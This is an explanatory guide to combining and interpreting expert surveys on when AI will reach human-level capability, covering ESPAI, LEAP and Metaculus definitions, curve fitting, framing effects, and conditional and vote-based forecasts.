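# How to Combine and Interpret Expert Surveys on Future AI Capabilities

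## What these surveys ask and how the answers are recorded

Expert surveys on AI collect forecasts from people who build or study AI systems. The organisers ask each participant when machines will reach some level of capability, or how likely they are to reach it by a given year, and then combine the answers. The public usually hears a single date, the year by which experts expect human-level AI.

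A single survey can supply several such dates, decades apart. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, questioned thousands of AI researchers for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* to estimate an even chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and an even chance by 2116 that they could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merged the answers to both questions, combined them by another method and arrived at 2073. A newspaper could accurately report any of the three as the experts' date. The dates differ because they depend on different choices about definitions and arithmetic, so readers need to know those choices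 to understand what a date means.

### The main kinds of survey

For ESPAI, AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who published at a leading AI venue in the previous year. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes, so each participant gets only a random subset of the questions. In 2023 there were 1,714 answers on the automation of all tasks and 774 on the automation of all occupations. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method. Before each round, the organisers have test participants think aloud while they answer, to check whether people understand the questions as intended.

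A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, with monthly rounds of questions for more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (generalists whom the institute's researchers picked for their accuracy on earlier questions) and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants also write down their reasons, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these rationales in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The eighth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), was the first to repeat a question from the opening wave. Repeating a question to a panel shows whether individuals have changed their minds. When a mass survey draws new respondents each time, a shift in the combined date may come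 from new opinions or from new people.

Polls at meetings are quicker and much smaller. In 2006, the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, handed out wireless voting devices and asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, 21 participants in a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave 2040 as the year by which a machine had an even chance of passing the Turing test (passing for a human in conversation). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports both results. The two polls differed in their questions and also in their participants, since a conference on AGI attracts people who think AGI is worth pursuing.

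Interviews usually cover fewer people than questionnaires, but in more depth. An interviewer can ask what someone means by a word, which a web form doesn't allow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though they disagreed about when it might happen. The academics doubted explosive growth more than the company researchers did. Twenty-five interviews are far too few to estimate what share of the field holds a view.

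### From the early polls to ESPAI

In the early 1970s, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Müller and Bostrom did much to shape the modern form of the question. In 2012 and 2013, they sent a survey to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two linked conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied.

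Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist, meaning a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts later used the same name for a harder target, so the two sets of dates do not describe the same event. Müller and Bostrom's median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. For the 90% question, 28 respondents, or one in six, ticked a box marked "never" instead of naming a year. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. Ranking "never" after every calendar year would have left the 2075 median unchanged or moved it later.

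AI Impacts and its collaborators ran the first ESPAI in 2016, surveying authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which included some of the 2016 respondents but reworded many of the questions. The second ESPAI followed in 2022, with questions almost identical to those of 2016 (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the pool from two venues to six, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. The fourth round dates from December 2024, but its results were not published until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports an analysed sample of 1,580 and 50% dates of 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, so the gap between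 the answers to the two questions persists.

### One respondent, three points and a curve

In October 2023, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) randomly assigned some machine-learning researchers the question about all tasks. The question came in two forms, also assigned at random. Half the participants saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and entered the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. The other half saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and entered the probability of HLMI within each. Both forms produce three pairs of a year and a probability.

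Suppose a respondent is given the fixed probabilities and answers 5, 20 and 50 years, which were the median answers in 2023. Her answers become three points on a graph, with years from the survey date on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis.

| Her answer | Calendar year | Probability she gives | Probability on a fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 years | 2043 | 50% | 50% |
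| 50 years | 2073 | 90% | 88% |

Three points don't give the probabilities for other years, such as 2033 or 2060, so the analysts draw a curve through the points, or as close to them as they can. This curve is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. It never falls, since an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, whose density at *t* years is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · *e*^(−*t*/*θ*). The analyst adjusts the shape *k* and the scale *θ* until the curve lies close to the answers. For this respondent, *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9 years work well, with a small miss at 2073, as shown in the table.

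A gamma curve sometimes fits a respondent's answers poorly, because it has only two adjustable numbers and generally cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He preferred curves that pass through all three points exactly, although using them made little difference to the combined result. Respondents never see the curves that analysts fit to their answers.

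The fitted curve can be used to find the year for a given probability or the probability for a given year. It reaches 50% in 2043, her median year. It reaches 10% in 2028, so she sees one chance in ten that the event happens by then. It reaches 90% in 2073, which leaves one chance in ten that the event happens later or never. The curve also gives about 24% by 2033 and about 69% by 2053, though she didn't enter either of those figures herself.

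An invented colleague who answers 18, 20 and 22 years also has a median year of 2043. An official deciding whether to prepare for HLMI by 2033 would get the same median year from both, yet she puts the chance of HLMI by then at roughly one in four and he puts it near zero. Quoting a single year omits this kind of information from combined results too. AI Impacts averages the individual curves, year by year, into an aggregate forecast. In 2023, the aggregate curve for all tasks reached 10% by 2027, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. "Experts expect HLMI by 2047" leaves out the 20% chance that it arrives within eight years of the survey and the 20% chance that it takes more than 87 years.

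A combined curve can also be wide because each expert is uncertain or because the experts disagree with each other. The average forecast is 50% by 2047 if ten people each say 50%, but also if five are sure the event will have happened by then and five are sure it will not. Murphy and colleagues report that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each account for about half of the total variation in forecasts on LEAP's questions.

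### Median, mean, quartile and odds

In another invented example, five people answer 5, 10, 20, 40 and 1,000 years. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, here 20. The mean is the sum divided by five, here 215, which is far from all five answers. The quartiles divide the sorted answers into quarters. Here the lower quartile is 10 and the upper quartile is 40, and the middle half of the answers lies between them.

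Some real answers are much larger than the 1,000 in this example. In 2023, respondents who were asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years and a mean of 1,310. For the automation of all occupations, the median was 70 years and the mean about 784,000. Answers can't be below zero but have no upper limit, so a few respondents can raise the mean by any amount. Müller and Bostrom's survey had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its form accepted years up to 5000, and the answers to its 50% question had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. Averaging probabilities is safer than averaging years, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

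"Median" has two meanings here, which causes confusion. The median answer of 20 years, or 2043, is what the middle respondent typed. The 2047 reported in headlines is the median year of the averaged curve, which also includes answers given in the other form and need not match any one respondent's answer.

Quartiles show how much experts disagree. Adamczewski reports that, in his merged version of the two questions, the middle half of experts gave full automation by 2048 a chance between 1% and 60%. He urges anyone summarising the survey to quote two points on the curve, such as the years when the probability reaches 20% and 80%, and never the 50% year alone. That seems right, and the quartiles should be included too where space allows.

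Odds express a probability as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, or *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 50% means odds of 1:1, 20% means 1:4, and 90% means 9:1. Odds are most useful for probabilities near 0% or 100%. A drop from 1% to 0.1% looks small because it is only 0.9 percentage points, but the odds fall about tenfold, from 1:99 to 1:999. Some methods of combining forecasts take this change into account, but a plain average hardly reflects it.

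### Measuring opinion and forecasting the world

People use these numbers for two purposes that need different evidence. One is to find out what AI researchers believe. For example, Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of ESPAI, writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that commentators had often assumed nobody working in AI worried about human extinction, and that the surveys showed that some did. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the researchers' worries are well founded. The finding would be unreliable if the invitation list missed part of the field, if those who answered differed in opinion from those who did not (non-response bias), or if people misread a question.

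The other purpose is to learn about the future, and even a perfect opinion poll can fail at that. If all 1,000 researchers in a field reply, all understand the question, and their median year is 2045, but the machine arrives in 2032, then the survey measured opinion without error and the forecast was still 13 years off. Conversely, ten forecasters with long and excellent records would be useless as a sample of what AI researchers think, but might well predict the future better.

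Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents know the technology but may lack skill in forecasting or knowledge of the non-technical forces that speed AI up or hold it back. In a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes against which to test anyone's accuracy. The few forecast dates that have passed provide little evidence. The median respondent in 2012–13 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, so its absence that year was the outcome that respondent considered 90% likely.

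Grace argues that the answers are worth using as forecasts because policy already rests on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. She adds that the answers are still rough estimates. This is a fair argument for using a survey rather than no forecast at all, but a weaker one for using a survey rather than the alternatives that Sarma and colleagues list, such as prediction markets and models built on trends in computing power. Whether a survey adds anything to those depends on how the organisers ran it and how the analyst treats the answers.

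Interpreting and combining expert surveys has a natural order, because an early mistake undermines every later step. The first step is to check what the organisers defined and what form their question took. The next is to check who answered, who did not, and how much a group of that size can show. It makes sense to combine the individual forecasts only after these checks, by pooling probabilities rather than counting how many people voted for each side. The combined figure can then give more weight to people with better records and better reasons. An older survey also needs adjusting for what has happened since, and the final forecast should be reported with its spread.

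## Which capability was defined

"Human-level AI" has no agreed meaning, so each survey supplies its own. Six questions bring out most of the differences between definitions:

1. Which tasks must machines do: all of them, most of them, or only those that need no physical work?
2. Compared with whom: a typical worker, a very good professional, or the best person alive?
3. How much may the machine cost to run?
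4. Is it enough that someone could build the machine, or must it be on sale or in use?
5. What must the respondent assume about the rest of the world?
6. Who decides that it has happened?

Suppose that in 2035 a company sells a system that does every kind of office work better than nine in ten professionals, at twice their cost, while robots still can't install a kitchen. The system would meet the definition of AGI in LEAP's spring 2026 survey. It wouldn't meet the definition of HLMI or FAOL, because both include physical work such as installing kitchens and require machines to be cheaper than workers. A forecaster who expected this system in 2035, and capable robots only in 2080, could give dates for AGI and HLMI that are 45 years apart without contradicting herself.

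### The wording of five questions

In the HLMI question, Grace and colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They also told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption.

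The FAOL question has the same jury exception and the same reminder about feasibility, but not the assumption about disruption. It defines full automation of labor as the point when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Neither question specifies whether "human workers" means typical workers or the best ones, whereas Müller and Bostrom had specified a typical human.

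In its LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI more exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The standard is the performance of professionals in 2025, so it doesn't rise if better tools later improve people's work. A system still counts if running it costs up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

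A footnote to the same post describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial AI system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher standard than that of the 90th-percentile professional, but the footnote sets no limit on cost and doesn't require success in every occupation, so a system could satisfy either version and fail the other. Panelists probably read the longer version, since the post presents it with the question. However, the institute publishes the question details for this wave separately, and anyone who relies on the date should check the definition there.

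Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. Both ask when someone will build, test and publicly announce a single system that passes a short list of tests. For the "weakly general" system, the tests are a Turing test, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and an old Atari game. For the "general" system, they are a longer and more adversarial Turing test, the assembly of a model car from instructions, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects (MMLU), and a set of programming problems (APPS). Ånestrand, who compared AGI questions of this kind, found that AI systems were closest to passing the tests of language and reasoning. Since one system must pass every test on a list, the date depends on the test that takes longest to pass.

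| | HLMI | FAOL | LEAP's AGI question | Metaculus's two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Every task | Every occupation | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A few named tests, one of them physical in the "general" question |
| Compared with whom | "Human workers", level not stated | "Human workers", level not stated | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Mostly fixed pass marks |
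| Cost | Below human cost | Below human cost | Up to five times human cost | No limit |
| Feasible or deployed | Feasible | Feasible | Commercially available | Built, tested and announced |
| Assumptions | No major disruption of science | None stated | For the date: that it happens before 2100 | None stated |
| Who decides | Nobody named | Nobody named | A majority of LEAP panelists | Metaculus staff |

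Reports often compare dates from different columns as if they answered the same question. Sarma and colleagues contrast prediction markets and computing-based models, which point to the 2030s, with the 2023 survey's date of 2047. Grace and colleagues compare their own dates with a Metaculus median that fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The gap between 2031 and 2047 exists partly because the first date is for passing a list of tests and the second is for doing every human task more cheaply than people do. Disagreement about the pace of progress may also contribute, but the dates alone don't show how much.

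### Tasks in 2047, occupations in 2116

The same problem appears within a single survey. In every round of ESPAI, the forecast date for automating all occupations has been more than 50 years later than the one for automating all tasks. The figures below for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from the report in Portfolio.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
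|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Curve-fitting and averaging didn't create this gap. It is already there in the raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulated:

| Median answer, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
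| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The typical respondent who was asked about occupations thought it would take 40 years to reach even a 10% chance. AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, so no one gave both answers. But each randomly assigned group had hundreds of people, so chance differences between the groups can't explain a gap this large.

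### Why the dates should nearly coincide

An occupation consists of tasks, including deciding what to do next and passing work on to colleagues. The HLMI definition covers "every task", so it includes these too. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what part of a surgeon's or a shop assistant's job a person would still do better.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising for this reason. Read literally, the definitions imply that FAOL should come at the same time as HLMI or before it, which is stricter than saying the two should "nearly coincide". HLMI implies FAOL, but FAOL doesn't obviously imply HLMI, since people do many things that belong to no occupation. The FAOL wording is also a little more lenient, because it only requires that the machines "could be built". Yet the survey dates put FAOL later than HLMI.

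### Competing explanations

Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so people in the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or collapses that halt research. A rough calculation suggests that this accounts for little of the gap. Suppose both groups held the same view of the technology and differed only in allowing for disruption. On Adamczewski's figures, the chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. To bring 50% down to 20%, the FAOL group would have to believe that disruption had at least a 60% chance of stopping progress by 2051. The same calculation for 2110, when HLMI stands at 80% and FAOL at 50%, gives only 38%. A 60% chance within three decades is very pessimistic, and it makes little sense for that chance to fall by 2110 unless research usually recovers after being stopped.

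The lead-up to the questions also differed. Before giving a date for full automation, the FAOL group estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. Suppose a respondent names midwives and answers 80 years. To be consistent, she cannot then give an earlier date for full automation. If she had been in the HLMI group, she might have thought of writing code and translating documents, and answered 20 years.

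Respondents may also have understood the words differently. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues suggested two possible misunderstandings, based on their experience testing the questions. Respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also take full automation of labor (FAOL) to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers, although the question expressly tells them to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues made the second mistake in a careful report on AGI forecasts, which states that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability. Survey respondents could easily have made it too, since they were working through a 15-minute questionnaire and had less time to check the wording.

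Adamczewski found that opinion on FAOL by 2080 and 2100 splits into two clusters, one giving it almost no chance and the other treating it as almost certain. HLMI answers show no such split at any date. The split could arise because respondents read the FAOL question differently, with some taking it literally and others thinking of employers, unions and customers who prefer a human. It could also arise because some researchers sincerely believe that a few jobs will never be automatable.

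### A real distinction or an unstable opinion

If the gap reflects a real distinction, researchers hold separate beliefs about when machines will do isolated tasks and when they will replace people in jobs, and each survey question measured one of those beliefs. If opinion is unstable, many researchers had no settled date in mind for either event and made one up based on what the questionnaire had just made them think about.

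The gap's persistence over four rounds doesn't show whether respondents see a real distinction or are reacting to the questionnaire, because either effect would persist while the wording stayed the same. The changes between rounds are a little more informative. From 2016 to 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Firm beliefs about two closely related events would normally move at least in the same direction. A better test would be to show the same people both definitions, ask for both dates, and let them revise their answers. Those who kept their dates far apart would have to explain what they thought separated the two events.

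Some respondents were probably thinking of a later and messier event than the one defined, and others were probably guessing. Portfolio reports that after the 2024 round the survey team still couldn't say why the gap was so large, though they thought the differences in definition and wording contributed.

The fact that other forecasts of human-level AI lie closer to HLMI does not by itself justify discarding FAOL. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered during their careers, and projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But progress in one research area is much more like progress on tasks than on whole occupations, so the agreement with HLMI partly reflects what respondents were asked.

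The FAOL procedure also has an advantage. A claim about *all* jobs depends on the hardest one, and the FAOL group had to think about the hardest one before answering. The HLMI group could give a date for "every task" without considering a difficult task. Until someone runs the test described above, readers should treat 2047 and 2116 as two answers to roughly the same question and conclude that wording can move the experts' date by decades, which is a reason for caution with any survey that used only one wording. Adamczewski's merged date does not explain what caused the gap.

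### Turning a conditional date into an unconditional one

LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. LEAP then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The 2050 date is a conditional forecast. It leaves out the one chance in five that the panel never agrees or agrees only after 2100. To include that chance, multiply:

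P(by year *t*) = P(before 2100) × P(by year *t*, given that it happens before 2100)

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Multiplied by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Experts therefore give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050, not an even chance. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50/80). That is halfway between the conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median year near 2057. Early dates move less than late ones. The year with a 25% chance moves only from 2039 to about 2042, while the year with a 75% chance moves from 2065 to a later year, up to 2100, that the published figures don't determine. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional chance by 2047 is about 40%.

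These products are approximate, because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Three invented panelists show the problem:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Chloe | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Ana is sure AGI will come but expects it to take a long time. Chloe thinks present methods will either produce AGI soon or fail altogether. Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' individual chances for 2050 is 27%. If the people who are most confident of AGI were also the ones who expect it soonest, Ben would be in the middle of every column and multiplying the medians would give the exact answer. Published medians don't show which pattern holds. When the individual answers are available, multiplying within each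 person first and combining afterwards avoids this error.

HLMI dates are also conditional on there being no major disruption of science, though hardly anyone quotes them that way. The survey gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that some disaster stops the research before then would lower that to 45%.

### A forecast of a verdict

LEAP's 80% is a forecast of what panelists will say, which may differ from what will be true. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrated the difference with an earlier LEAP question about "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by 2030. In the example, a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects the panel to declare it 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Her probability that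 the panel will declare rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above her 23% for rapid progress itself.

That earlier question was also complicated because it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's report at first presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. After titotal's criticism, the institute reworded it as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid". At least one panelist admitted misreading the question. The institute defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. That is a good reason to ask about the votes, but a survey can still ask directly how likely each scenario is, and titotal recommends asking both questions.

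The AGI question asks for a probability, so it avoids the confusion about percentages, but the answers still depend on how panelists expect the panel to rule. Doubt about the panel's accuracy moves both high and low probabilities toward the middle. A panelist who expects the panel to err one time in ten, in either direction, and who answers 80%, must believe that AGI itself is 87.5% likely by 2100 (0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8). The date can also shift, because a majority may take years to accept that a system already on sale meets every condition. A panel that started in 2025 will also need many new members to keep voting into the 2090s.

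### What can be compared across definitions

Even when definitions differ, if event B can't happen unless event A has happened, then B can't be more probable than A by the same date, and B's median year can't be earlier than A's. This rule applies only when B is at least as demanding as A on every line of the checklist. For example, lowering the permitted cost in LEAP's definition from five times the cost of human labor to the same cost makes the event strictly harder. The rule doesn't apply to the two Metaculus questions, although their names suggest it does, because a system could assemble the model car and pass the exams but still fail the Atari game.

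The forecasts for HLMI and LEAP's AGI don't contradict each other, even though the event that seems harder got the higher probability. HLMI seems harder because it adds physical work, covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The authors surveyed in 2023 gave it a 50% chance by 2047, while LEAP's experts in 2026 gave AGI about 40% by 2050. However, LEAP's definition also requires a product on the market and a favourable majority, which HLMI does not, and the HLMI question includes an assumption about disruption. Different people also gave the two answers, and they may disagree. The forecasts would contradict each other only if the same group, or random halves of it, gave an event a higher probability than a broader event that strictly contains it. The HLMI and FAOL answers appear to do this when read literally.

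Used with care, the rule gives limits for events that nobody asked about. For example, an official might want to know when a ministry could buy software that outperforms an average clerk on most office tasks. This is less demanding than LEAP's AGI in every respect, so if the panel's verdict is reliable, the experts' answers imply a chance of at least about 40% by 2050. For a system that meets all of LEAP's conditions and can also install a kitchen, their answers imply a chance of at most about 40% by the same date.

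## How the form of the question changes the answer

Survey organisers can get different dates from the same definition, depending on whether they ask respondents for a year or a probability. The 2023 ESPAI shows how large the difference can be, because it asked half the respondents for years at fixed probabilities and the other half for probabilities at fixed years.

### One definition, two sets of dates

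At the median, the two forms should agree. If half of a group expects HLMI to reach an even chance within 20 years, that same half would put the chance within 20 years at 50% or more, so the group's median probability for 20 years would be 50%. Adamczewski chose the median for his combined forecast because it gives the same result whether he applies it to years or to probabilities. The raw answers he tabulated don't agree:

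| Median answer on HLMI, 2023 | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a 10% chance | 5 years | 10 years |
| Time until a 50% chance | 20 years | 40 years |
| Chance within 20 years | 50% | 30% |

The fixed-years group put both the 10% and the 50% date twice as far into the future as the fixed-probabilities group did. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio when they averaged the fitted curves for each group separately. The 50% date was 17 years away (2040) with fixed probabilities and 34 years away (2057) with fixed years. The combined date of 2047 falls between them. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved from the 2022 round to the 2023 round.

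The effect also appears in forecasts for a single job, such as those Adamczewski examined of when machines could fully replace retail salespeople. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance by 2043 or sooner. If the fixed-years group had held the same views, about 85% of them would have put the chance by 2043 at 50% or more, but their median answer was 50%.

The median respondent reached a 50% chance of FAOL after 70 years when the question fixed the probabilities, and gave it a 10% chance within 50 years when the question fixed the years. One person could hold both views, since a probability can rise from 10% to 50% in 20 years. A fair comparison uses the same probability in both forms. The 10% chance came after 40 years with fixed probabilities and after 50 with fixed years, so the fixed-years form again gave the later date, but by a quarter rather than a factor of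 two. The forms can't be compared at 50%, because the median answer in the fixed-years group never got that high.

### What random assignment adds

A difference between two surveys could come from different people, different months or different definitions. AI Impacts ruled these out by randomly assigning equal proportions of respondents to each form. The HLMI analysis included 875 people who were given fixed probabilities and 837 who were given fixed years. Chance can't plausibly explain a twofold difference between groups that large, so it is almost certainly a framing effect, caused by the form of the question. The fixed-years form also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

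According to AI Impacts, each respondent got the same form of question throughout the questionnaire, to reduce confusion. Because nobody answered both forms, the data can't show how many people would contradict themselves, or which answer they would keep if someone pointed out the conflict.

The framing effect is smaller than the disagreement between individuals. Within the fixed-years group, estimates of the chance of HLMI in 20 years ranged from 4% at the 15th percentile to 75% at the 85th, while the two groups' medians differed by 20 percentage points. But some of the spread in the merged data comes from the form of the question. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

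Trends between survey rounds are more reliable than the forecast dates. Grace and colleagues point out that even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The organisers used the same two question forms in both rounds, so the form can't explain why the forecast became shorter.

### Possible causes

Grace and colleagues report the effect without explaining it. One possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number already in mind and adjust it too little. Respondents given fixed probabilities may count forward from the present and stop too soon, which makes their dates too early. Respondents given fixed years may start with a low probability for the first decade and raise it for later ones. If they raise it too little, the dates implied by their answers are too late. Anchoring would therefore push the two groups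 in opposite directions, as observed.

Respondents may also take hints from the numbers printed on the form. The periods of 10, 20 and 40 years could suggest that HLMI will arrive in the next few decades, but that would make the fixed-years group's dates earlier, and they were later, so this hint can't be the main cause of the gap. The fixed-probabilities form asks for the year when the chance of HLMI reaches 90%, which implies that it will get that high. This hint fits the data better. A sceptic who thinks HLMI has only a 60% chance of ever happening can't name such a year. She can write "never", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years, but the blank suggests that she should give a number. This can't fully explain the gap, because the groups already differ by a factor of two at a 10% chance, for which the sceptic can name a year.

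Some of the effect may come from respondents misreading the question. Suppose a respondent thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first decade, 30% in the second, and 50% in the two decades after that. The correct entries for 10, 20 and 40 years are 20%, 50% and 100%, because each period includes the earlier ones. If he enters 20%, 30% and 50%, his forecast looks much later than he intended. Grace and colleagues removed answers that added up to 100% only when the same person had given falling probabilities on another question. The check would have missed anyone who made this mistake but whose numbers always rose, and it is not known how many people did so.

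A new experiment could separate these causes by randomly varying the periods, for example 10, 20 and 40 years for some people and 20, 50 and 100 for others. ESPAI doesn't provide this comparison, because everyone who saw the HLMI question with fixed years was given 40 years as the longest period. Its other milestone questions go up to 50 years. The difference comes from a mistake in an earlier round that the organisers kept for consistency.

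Anchors can have far larger effects on estimates of very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Estimates fell by a factor of almost a million when the form included the odds of some unlikely events as examples. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less easily swayed, given their training with numbers.

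Other changes of wording make little difference. In ESPAI's three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more ranged only from 41% to 51%, and part of that difference is reasonable because one version covered only the next 100 years. When the organisers added an example about biased AI to their description of safety research, they found no significant change in how highly respondents ranked that research. There seems to be no way to tell which changes matter without testing them.

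### A forecast of votes

The form of LEAP's 2025 question about slow, moderate and rapid progress caused a different problem. Murphy and colleagues described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies in between. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

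The average expert predicted 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the project, originally gave these shares as the chances of the scenarios, as the institute's report had.

An invented panel shows why that reading fails. Dora, Emil and Farah all predict that 30 of 100 panelists will vote for "rapid":

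| Forecaster | Her or his chance of rapid progress | Votes for "rapid" if it happens | Votes for "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0% | Irrelevant | 30 | 30 |
| Emil | 30% | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Farah | 60% | 50 | 0 | 30 |

Dora, Emil and Farah predict the same share of votes for rapid progress, but they assign it different probabilities. Dora is sure that progress won't be rapid, but she expects 30 colleagues to exaggerate it. Emil trusts the panel completely, so he is the only one whose predicted share equals his probability. Farah thinks rapid progress is more likely than not, but expects half the panel to deny it. An analyst who sees only their predictions can't recover their probabilities.

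Even Emil has trouble answering, because he expects either 100 votes or none, and his average, 30, is a result he considers impossible. His best answer depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the square of the error, as in LEAP, he should enter 30. If the penalty were the size of the error, he should enter 0, because he considers zero votes more likely than 100. Few people will work this out in the middle of a long questionnaire.

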